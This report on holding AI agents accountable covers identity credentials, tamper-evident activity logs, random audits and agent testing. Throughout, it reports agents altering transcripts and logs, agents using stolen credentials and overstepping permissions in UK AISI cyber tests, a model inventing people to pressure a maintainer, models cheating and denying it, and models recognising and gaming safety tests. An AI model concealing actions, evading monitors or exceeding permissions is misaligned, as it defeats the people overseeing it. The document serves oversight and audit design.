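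NIST's planned demonstration concerns agents in enterprise settings, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains. This is the easier half of the problem, because a company can already use several protocols, listed in NIST's August post, to identify its own agents and limit their access. A business dealing with a consumer's agent has little or no control over how that agent identifies itself, and NIST says work on credentials for such agents is in its early phases. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official, Doug Cossa, said in August that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

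### Locally run models, chains of agents and stolen credentials

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own computer. No developer processes the agent's requests, and nobody can make its owner attach an identifier. Meunier and Major accept this limit because their scheme is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their clients. A supplier could refuse orders from unidentified agents, but it also sells to people, and a local agent using a normal browser and a person's password can pass for a person.

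Employers have a better chance of finding such an agent because they control the computer it runs on. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes the traces that unsanctioned agents leave on company machines. A working agent often appears as a group of linked programs, including its tool servers and the browsers they control. Settings files can reveal an agent even when it isn't running. But many agents also read settings in individual project folders, and the study's detector checked only the settings files in the user's profile, so it missed tools set up for a single project.

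Authorisation can be hard to verify across a chain of agents. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a logistics company's agent to sort out a freight charge, and the second agent starts a third, which contacts the supplier. A signature from the third agent may identify the logistics company, but the supplier still doesn't know whether the manufacturer authorised anything. Under Meunier and Major's draft, one signer can include an earlier signer's signature, but this proves only that the earlier signature was there, not that there was consent or delegation.

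NIST points to work on "transaction tokens", which would carry information about authority along the chain and help ensure that each agent can pass on only part of its own authority. The purchasing agent, if allowed to pay $5,000, might pass on only the right to read one invoice. Flanagan reports that engineers at an IETF meeting in San Francisco held an exploratory session on delegation and traceability. They also discussed a more basic confusion in OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to accounts, over whether it is identifying a piece of software or one running copy of it. Until engineers resolve such questions, the supplier will have to rely on the logistics company's word and on whatever records the agents left.

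Stolen credentials, like those the agents used against Hugging Face, are worse, because they make an identifier point to the wrong party. NIST explains that many agents carry access tokens that work for whoever holds them, and that these tokens are often stored unprotected in settings files and logs. It recommends tokens that expire quickly, allow only narrow access and work only for a holder who can prove possession of a secret key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

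Signed requests make an agent harder to impersonate, because a thief needs the private key and can't get it by watching traffic. A thief who does get the key can sign as the agent until the operator notices and websites refresh their copies of the public key. An identifier is therefore good evidence of whose credential was used, but weaker evidence of who used it. Investigators can start from it, but a court or an insurer should not treat it as proof of responsibility.

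### Registries, platform monitoring and voluntary disclosure

Outsiders could learn more about deployed agents through registries, monitoring by platforms and voluntary disclosure. A registry lists agents and their owners. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a version for businesses, in which an administrator could look up an agent's name, identifier, owner and permissions, review its past tasks and shut it down. A public registry would presumably contain less information, because few companies would publish their agents' permissions.

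Platform monitoring relies on companies that already handle agents' traffic. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could together observe a large share of agent activity. Monitoring can also happen where the agent runs. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

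| | Coverage | Cost | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Any agent whose owner registers it, including in-house agents | Small for each owner, large for whoever verifies entries and keeps them current | Easy, unless banks and websites refuse unregistered agents |
| Platform monitoring | Most agents on hosted models, but none on local models | Large for the platform, with a high cost to users' privacy | Harder, since the owner must switch to a local model or split work among providers |
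| Voluntary disclosure | Mostly well-known products | Small | Trivial, since a company can publish nothing |

The costs in the table are rough judgments. Platform monitoring looks strongest for aggregate figures because it doesn't depend on each deployer's cooperation. It is less useful for judging a single action, since OpenAI or Anthropic may see the purchasing agent request a $4,900 payment without knowing that the company's limit is $5,000 or that the bank account is new. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar problem on business platforms, where neither the platform nor its customer can fully see what the other contributed to an agent.

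A company can also keep records without noticing what they contain. Noam Kolt observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design agents to document their own activity in detail, but that agents act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. OpenAI, for example, held the records of the Medicare breach but discovered the breach only in a later review. Outsiders would see only what the platform chose to share, unless the law required more.

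A registry is much more useful if someone checks it before an agent can do anything serious. Banks are obvious candidates to check it, since a payment has to pass through one even if the agent runs on a local model. Chan's paper likewise suggests that IDs are most warranted where agents can have a large effect, such as when they make financial transactions or contact real people.

### The privacy objection

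Identifiers that make agents visible can also expose their users. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions reveal far more than the visits. If several services can link an agent's activity to the same person, they could assemble a profile that none of them could build alone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

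Flanagan's first proposal is to share less information. A website may need to know that an agent has permission to book a flight, but it can often check this without learning who gave the permission. This works well for many routine requests, but it depends on every service not asking for more information than it needs.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a technical answer in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. An operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks, for example, that the operator is a real company. The anchor then issues a signed endorsement. The agent shows that it has a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. In return, it receives a credential that allows a set number of requests. The website can verify that the anchor has approved the agent, but not which of the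 anchor's clients it is dealing with.

The proposal is an early draft with little security analysis, and websites might still recognise agents by their internet addresses. Its larger drawback is that the credential is deliberately anonymous. A website could limit how many requests an agent makes, but it could not use the credential to block a particular agent, connect its visits or audit its behaviour. Even the anchor could not match a credential to the operator that had registered. If an agent with such a credential broke into a server, investigators could not use the credential to find its owner, even with a court order.

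Anonymous access therefore suits reading better than acting. The purchasing agent could browse a supplier's catalogue anonymously and identify itself when it places an order. The manufacturer would lose little, because the supplier already has to know who its customer is. Flanagan's traveller could also search anonymously, and the airline would need a name to issue the ticket but would not need to know about the interview.

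## What records must an agent leave behind?

An identifier can help a supplier find out whose agent placed an order, but not why the agent placed it or whether anyone approved it. Answering those questions requires an activity log, a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, decisions, tool calls and effects.

To reconstruct one action, an auditor needs the agent's instructions, the versions of its model and software, and the permissions it had at the time. The auditor also needs whatever the agent read from memory, each tool call with its inputs and results, the effect on the outside world, and any human approval. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts about attacks on agents and produced a longer list that includes connections to other agents and the intermediate states of sub-agents. They also want to record what an agent writes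 to memory, because an attacker can plant a false note long before the agent acts on it.

### A disputed payment

Suppose the purchasing agent paid the $3,400 invoice in June, and in July the supplier complains that the money never arrived. The manufacturer's auditor opens this invented log:

| Entry | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Run starts. Model version 5.1, harness version 2.7, instruction file 12 |
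| 2 | 09:14:02 | Permissions: read mailbox, edit supplier records, pay up to $5,000 without approval |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Reads email 8841 and invoice: $3,400, bank account ending 7702 |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | Looks up purchase order: $3,150 |
| 5 | 09:14:31 | Reads supplier's website: notice of freight surcharges |
| 6 | 09:14:40 | Reads its own note of March 3: "This supplier sends new bank details by email" |
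| 7 | 09:14:44 | Changes supplier's account from ending 2210 to ending 7702. Approval: none required |
| 8 | 09:14:52 | Pays $3,400 to account ending 7702. Approval: none required. Bank confirmation 60318 |

With all eight entries, the auditor can establish that the agent sent the money to the wrong account but stayed within its permissions, because the company had let it change bank details without approval.

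Without entry 1, the auditor can't tell whether the agent had been told to compare invoices with purchase orders. Without entry 2, nobody can say whether the payment was within the agent's authority, since the limit may have changed since June. Without entry 6, the agent seems to have made a new mistake that morning, and the auditor has no reason to look into what happened in March. Without entry 7, the auditor can't tell whether the agent or a clerk changed the account. Without the bank's confirmation, the log shows only that the agent tried to pay.

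The words "none required" also matter because a blank approval field could mean that nobody needed to approve the payment, that the agent skipped a required approval, or that a manager approved it and the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run, so that an auditor can distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded.

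The log should also include failed attempts. If the payment tool refuses a $5,200 payment and the agent then sends two payments of $2,600, a log of only successful actions would contain two routine payments and no sign that the agent had got around its limit.

Nian and colleagues, who argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable, propose a short disclosure form called an Auditability Card. It has six questions:

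- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run does the record cover?
- Which rules can a program check against it?
- How far back can an auditor trace responsibility?
- What protects the record from changes?
- What happens if logs are missing?

They fill in a card for Aegis, their own tool for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis records each call's full inputs and output, but it only partly traces who started a chain of delegated work, and it can't recover missing logs. The card has no pass mark, so a vendor could answer every question honestly and reveal that its agent records almost nothing.

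Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. In the team's trial, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The team also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security flaws, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These flaws are little direct evidence of how well the projects keep records. The team built all the tools behind these results, studied no commercial agents, and has not yet completed a full audit of a deployed system.

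### Protecting the log from changes

In OpenAI's July tests, some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The first protection is therefore a separate program that the agent cannot edit, which sits between the agent and its tools and records every call. The agent's own account can be useful, but it isn't independent evidence.

The next step is to link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and changing a single character of the data changes the code. The program computes the hash of entry 7 from the text of entry 7 and the hash of entry 6, then uses that hash to compute the hash of entry 8. If somebody later changes "7702" to "2210" in entry 7, the hashes no longer match from entry 7 onward.

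A person who controls the whole log can recompute all its hashes. So the company also needs separate custody. It could send the latest hash every hour to an outside party, such as its auditor. The outside party doesn't need to see any invoices. If the company later rewrites the log, the new hashes won't match the ones the auditor holds.

Digital signatures don't remove the need for this step. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of their four-level scale of integrity because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. But if the manufacturer holds the signing key, it can alter the log and sign it again. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) handle this case better in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* by ranking evidence according to who could have altered it. An agent's own narrative ranks lowest. The agent can't alter logs that the provider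 controls, but the provider can. If an outsider has witnessed a log's hashes, nobody can change the log afterwards without detection. The best evidence comes from protected hardware that can prove which program produced a record, which guards against entries that are false when written.

Finally, the company must keep the log for as long as someone might need it. The purchasing agent's log contains other people's emails and bank details, so keeping everything forever puts their privacy at risk. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and hashed summaries but have not established which methods keep enough detail for an audit. If the company deletes the March note and keeps only its hash, an auditor can use the hash to check a surviving copy but not to recover the note.

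### An intact log can still be incomplete

Hashes can reveal changes to a log, but not actions that were never logged. If the purchasing agent can also reach the bank through a web browser that the logging program doesn't monitor, it can make a payment that leaves no entry, and every hash in the log will still match.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use measurements from a company that checks public web addresses to illustrate the problem. The company excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, its software had stopped at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a reading is valid but covers only the content before the cutoff. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. The manufacturer might declare that its log covers every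 call to the mailbox and payment tools in June but no browser sessions. An auditor would then know to ask about the browser, and could compare the log with the bank's statement to find payments that have no entry.

Work that passes between agents is harder to reconstruct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that even when every agent keeps a readable log, the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across all of them. Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. Even knowing which agent wrote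 a passage would not show whether a payment complied with the rules.

A complete log can also be too large to read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on AI processing to study the Hugging Face attack. Besides the 1,300 transcripts, the agents had left about 1.2 million file fragments on their message board. Few companies would spend that much to trace a missing $3,400, which is a good reason to keep short, structured entries that an ordinary program can check.

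### Random audits and concealment

If auditors can't examine every run, they can examine a random few and make the penalty for misconduct severe. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out mathematically when this deters an agent that can hide what it did. They start from the standard idea in the economics of crime that a large enough penalty lets inspections be rare. Penalties for people are limited because nobody can pay more than they have. A developer can make the penalty for its own agent as large as it likes, because it writes the training objective. But the developer still has to act on evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

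In Gans and Holden's model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history. The developer commits in advance to a random draw of audits. They prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn the result of the draw before it acts, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

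A simplified example, which is not from their paper, shows why surviving evidence matters. Treat an audit as a deterrent when

audit probability × chance that evidence survives × sanction > gain from misconduct.

Suppose the gain from a violation is 1, the sanction is 20 and the audit probability is 10%. If evidence always survives, the expected sanction is 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the gain, so the audit deters the violation. If evidence survives only 40% of the time, the expected sanction falls to 0.8 and the audit no longer deters. The developer could restore deterrence by raising the sanction above 25. If no evidence survives, the expected sanction is zero however large the sanction is.

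In the example, the chance that evidence survives is fixed, but in the model the agent influences it. Suppose hiding reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5 and cuts the chance that evidence survives from 100% to 40%.

| Audit probability | Agent's net gain if it doesn't hide | Net gain if it hides | What it does | Chance that an audit catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.18 | Misbehaves openly | 4% |
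| 6% | −0.20 | 0.02 | Misbehaves and hides it | 2.4% |
| 10% | −1.00 | −0.30 | Behaves | n/a |

Increasing auditing from 4% to 6% makes the agent harder to catch but doesn't stop its violations. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen in general. More auditing deters some agents and leads the rest to conceal more, so the share of violators that auditors catch can fall. If a developer audits more and finds less, its agents may have stopped committing violations or learned to hide them. The agents that continue can also do more harm to outsiders.

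Gans and Holden calculate the required audit probability by dividing the agent's net gain from each kind of misconduct by the chance that evidence survives, and then by the sanction. The largest result is the threshold. Here the results are 5% for open misconduct and 6.25% for hidden misconduct, so the developer must audit more than 6.25% of runs. If the agent could erase all the evidence at a loss of 0.5, the chance that evidence survives would be zero, and no audit probability or sanction would be enough. The developer could still increase that loss or reward the agent for stopping. With a credit of 0.6 for stopping, misconduct would gain the agent only 0.4 more than stopping, which is less than the 0.5 it would lose by erasing the evidence.

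Predictable audits are also weak. If the same agent can spend 0.2 to find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, it can misbehave only when none is. The developer would then have to audit at least 80% of runs to make finding out unprofitable, however large the sanction. Gans and Holden prove a general version of this result. It most weakens the case for rare audits with severe sanctions, which otherwise look cheap.

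Gans and Holden apply the model to the Hugging Face attack and conclude that the penalty was too small. The evidence did not fail, because the record of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Agents expected disqualification, which meant they could lose only the credit for the task. Stopping earned no credit either, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than stopping. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. The explanation fits METR's account of the agents' motives well, but it is a theory applied after the event, and it assumes that an agent understands the odds and responds to them.

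### What does a sanction mean for software?

An agent has no money to lose. In Gans and Holden's model, the developer trains it on an objective that includes the sanction. They caution that a formal penalty does not necessarily change which action the agent prefers.

Telling an agent about a penalty may do very little to deter it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and was instructed in its profile to create conflict, so the result mostly reflects one agent with unusual instructions. The researchers suggest that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on what happens to it.

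Penalising cheating during training can reduce it, but can also teach an agent to hide it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an agent that cannot solve 30% of its tasks and a monitor that catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. Once the developer penalises cheating, the agent works honestly on the tasks it can solve and cheats secretly on the others. If the reward for reporting an unsolvable task is high enough, it reports those tasks instead. Gans and Holden make a similar case for rewarding agents that stop. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that developers should keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals they monitor, because training may otherwise teach agents to evade monitoring.

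The manufacturer can't retrain the model behind its purchasing agent, but it can replace the agent, change its instructions or revoke its permission to edit bank details. These measures work by prevention, so the agent doesn't have to fear them. Fines, damages and lost contracts fall on the company. A company can pay only so much, so auditors can't rely on very rare checks backed by enormous penalties. A company may also prefer to log less if a fuller record could prove it was at fault. Auditors can reduce that temptation by counting a missing required entry as a failure in itself.

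### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

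Pustozerova and colleagues note that these articles don't prescribe specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds gradually. If the purchasing agent were high-risk and the supplier complained in October, the company could already have deleted the log entry showing where the March note came from. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even detailed logs of tool calls and model versions would not be enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight.

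None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment was signed on July 8 and took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery, from August 2, 2028.

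Many agents will remain outside the rules after those dates. The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore likely to be covered, while one that writes software, answers routine customer questions or pays invoices generally is not. Coverage depends on the agent's purpose, not on how independently it acts or how much money it can move. The manufacturer could raise its purchasing agent's limit from $5,000 to $5 million and still have no duty under Article 12 to log the agent's payments.

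## What must be tested besides the model?

After something goes wrong, an activity log helps people work out what an agent did. A test should reveal the problem earlier, but many published scores measure only whether an agent finishes its work. A purchasing agent could pay every forged invoice and still get a perfect score on such a test, as long as it also paid every genuine invoice correctly.

In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt of the IT consultancy Caylent says many teams test an agent "on the happy path" and far fewer test it with failing tools, ambiguous instructions or orders hidden in documents. In the same article, Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su advises companies to evaluate the full agent system. Agents need seven kinds of test besides capability tests.

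| Test | What testers measure | A failure by the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Share of runs with an action outside the agent's authority | It splits a $5,200 payment in two to avoid approval |
| Hostile instructions | Share of planted instructions that the agent follows | It changes bank details because text in an invoice tells it to |
| Honesty | Whether the agent's account matches the log | It reports checking a purchase order that it never opened |
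| Long tasks | Whether failures increase with more steps or more time | In week three it pays a supplier that the manager blocked in week one |
| Groups | Whether agents behave differently together | Two agents each assume that the other checked the invoice |
| Stop orders | Time until activity ends, and what continues | A scheduled payment goes out after the manager stops the agent |
| Updates | Whether any of these results change with a new version | It pays forgeries that the old version rejected |

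### Staying within permissions

One of the most detailed recent results on permissions came from a July 2026 test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents used their internet access to act against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

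The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the 21% figure doesn't apply to ordinary office use. It is also unclear which rule the agents broke. They had internet access to download tools, and nobody had told them to leave strangers alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also overstepped in runs with the necessary instructions. Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the permitted actions before the first run.

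Testers should also check separately whether the agent stays within a limit and whether the system enforces it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget that "instruction is not containment". For the purchasing agent, testers could repeatedly send a $5,200 invoice and count how often the agent tries to pay it without approval. They would then send a $5,200 order straight to the payment tool. If the tool accepts it, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

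Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for either check. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

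### Resisting hostile instructions

Much of what the purchasing agent reads comes from strangers, and any of it may contain instructions to the agent. Engineers call the use of such instructions to manipulate an agent prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers used instructions in an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal sensitive information without its user's knowledge.

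To measure resistance, testers plant hostile instructions in emails, invoices, web pages and stored notes, then count how many the agent follows. They also need harmless documents, since an agent that refuses every invoice would resist every attack hidden in one. The trial of the Aegis checking tool described earlier included both, but it measured a filter around the agent, not how often the model itself would follow hostile text.

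Dennis Xu of the research firm Gartner recommends testing whether an attacker can make an agent misuse a tool that it has permission to use. Such attacks are harder to block because permission checks don't stop them. For example, the purchasing agent is allowed to edit bank details, so it could change them if a forged invoice contained instructions to do so. The attacker may also be another agent. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick up and execute them.

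### Honesty about its own work

An agent can also fail or cheat and then report success. UK AISI looked for this in five frontier models that it gave cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating, revised it several times and checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. UK AISI still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

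Testers should score whether an agent cheats separately from whether it reports its actions honestly. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut and discloses it, a manager can at least repair the damage. A purchasing agent would fail the honesty test if its summary listed an invoice as matched to a purchase order but the log didn't show that it had looked up the order. This comparison requires a log that the agent can't edit.

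### The third joint testing exercise

Reading long logs takes people a lot of time, so testers often have one AI model judge another. An international network of government AI institutes examined this practice in its third joint testing exercise, on agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models, and kept the models anonymous.

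Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, in nine languages including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models served as judges, and people reviewed their judgments. In English, agents passed about 40% of the safety tests, slightly more than in the other languages overall. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other.

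In an earlier exercise on conversational tasks, pass rates had reached about 99%. The gap is a good reason not to rely on a model's safety record in conversation when giving it tools. It isn't a precise measure of how much harder agents are to make safe, because the two exercises used different models and topics, and the agents ran with minimal guardrails.

The AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. For most languages, they were too lenient because they missed inconsistencies that people noticed. UK AISI concluded that the AI judges could not yet reliably replace people. Newer models may be better judges, but testers would have to check this by comparing them with human reviewers in the same way.

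In the UK-led work on cybersecurity, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They started with ten attempts per task, then varied settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. The agents also ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated what the agents could do.

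The participants concluded that testers should examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, because it can behave unsafely and still reach a harmless result. Testers should define failures clearly and distinguish an agent that refuses to leak data from one that tries but can't operate the database. Tools should be realistic, partly so that agents are less likely to notice they are in a simulation. Testers should also confirm that every task is possible. In UK AISI's July 2026 tests, faulty prompts led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

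### Long tasks and groups of agents

The cybersecurity teams also doubled the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and saw almost no additional successes. One model tended to stop early, and the other continued without achieving much. That result is probably out of date, because UK AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

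Safety testers need to know whether an agent's behaviour changes as it works. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only with long-term goals, repeated interactions or conflicting instructions. Testers can look for such behaviour by presenting the same temptation at step 5 and at step 500 and comparing the failure rates. Some tests also have to span weeks, because a one-day test could not show that a false note the purchasing agent stores in March will misdirect a payment in June.

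Groups of agents need their own tests because agents that behave well alone may not do so together. Testers could run 20 agents in isolation, give another 20 a shared folder, and compare how often each set breaks a rule. Agents may also form unplanned groups. METR found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. In UK AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents, but describes multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

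### Stop orders and updates

Interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent safely, is another of the ten principles. A stop test should measure how long the agent takes to stop and what remains active afterwards, such as a sub-agent, a scheduled payment or a login. Testers should also tell the agent to stop at awkward moments. For example, if a manager stops the purchasing agent just after it changes a supplier's bank details, a clerk may later pay the new account.

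An agent stopping when asked is different from its operators shutting it down. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on July 28, which shows how the institute's staff and systems performed but not whether the agents would have stopped if asked. Follow-up tests of Mythos 5 found "resistance to stopping the attack", according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). This could mean that the model continued despite new information, not that it defied an order. A shutdown can also miss a copy of the agent, as OpenAI's first shutdown did after the Hugging Face attack.

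Any of these test results can become outdated when the company changes the model, the instructions or a tool. The effect of a change is hard to predict. In the temperature experiment, the same change hurt one model but not the other. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests after each change, with enough runs to detect a difference. Suppose the purchasing agent paid 2 of 200 forged invoices before an update and 6 of 200 afterwards. The rate tripled, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally good.

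### What do 3,000 clean runs prove?

Suppose testers run an agent 3,000 times and see no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than about once in 1,000 runs. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs without a failure.

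The result is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower. But it still allows about 1,000 failures in a million tasks.

| Clean runs | Ceiling on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6% | About 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The Aegis trial, with its 48 blocked attacks, belongs in the top row. Small numbers also limit what we can conclude from UK AISI's July test about the five models that never overstepped. They had 44 runs between them, so even if they all shared one failure rate, it could be as high as 6.6%, which is above the 2.9% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

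If the purchasing agent makes 200 payments a week, 3,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bad payments a year. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise that limit to about 1 in 630. If an AI judge that catches only three-quarters of failures found none, the limit would be 1 in 750.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. Sending the same forged invoice 3,000 times mostly tests how the agent handles that one invoice. UK AISI's runs weren't fully independent either, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

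A bigger problem is that the test tasks may not resemble the real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about 1 in 47,000, and later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, so the four incidents amount to about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the extra transcripts were irrelevant, not because Claude had become safer. A scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million for closer review. Similarly, 3,000 clean runs on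 ordinary invoices are almost no evidence of how an agent will handle forged ones.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens the bound further because the model may behave well only when it suspects one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers can't rely on a model to mention it.

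In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because suspecting a test is easier than correctly telling tests from real work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months, as Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

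In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it identifies a task as a possible test, and never identifies real work that way. If it identifies 80% of 3,000 clean runs as possible tests, only the other 600 show how it would behave in real use. The ceiling on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, or 5,000 failures in a million tasks. At 96%, only 120 runs are informative, and the ceiling is about 1 in 40. At 100%, the runs provide no evidence about real use.

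Nobody knows how close current models are to this worst case. According to UK AISI, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, but they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

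Anthropic also examines models' internal activity for signs of awareness that they are being tested. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

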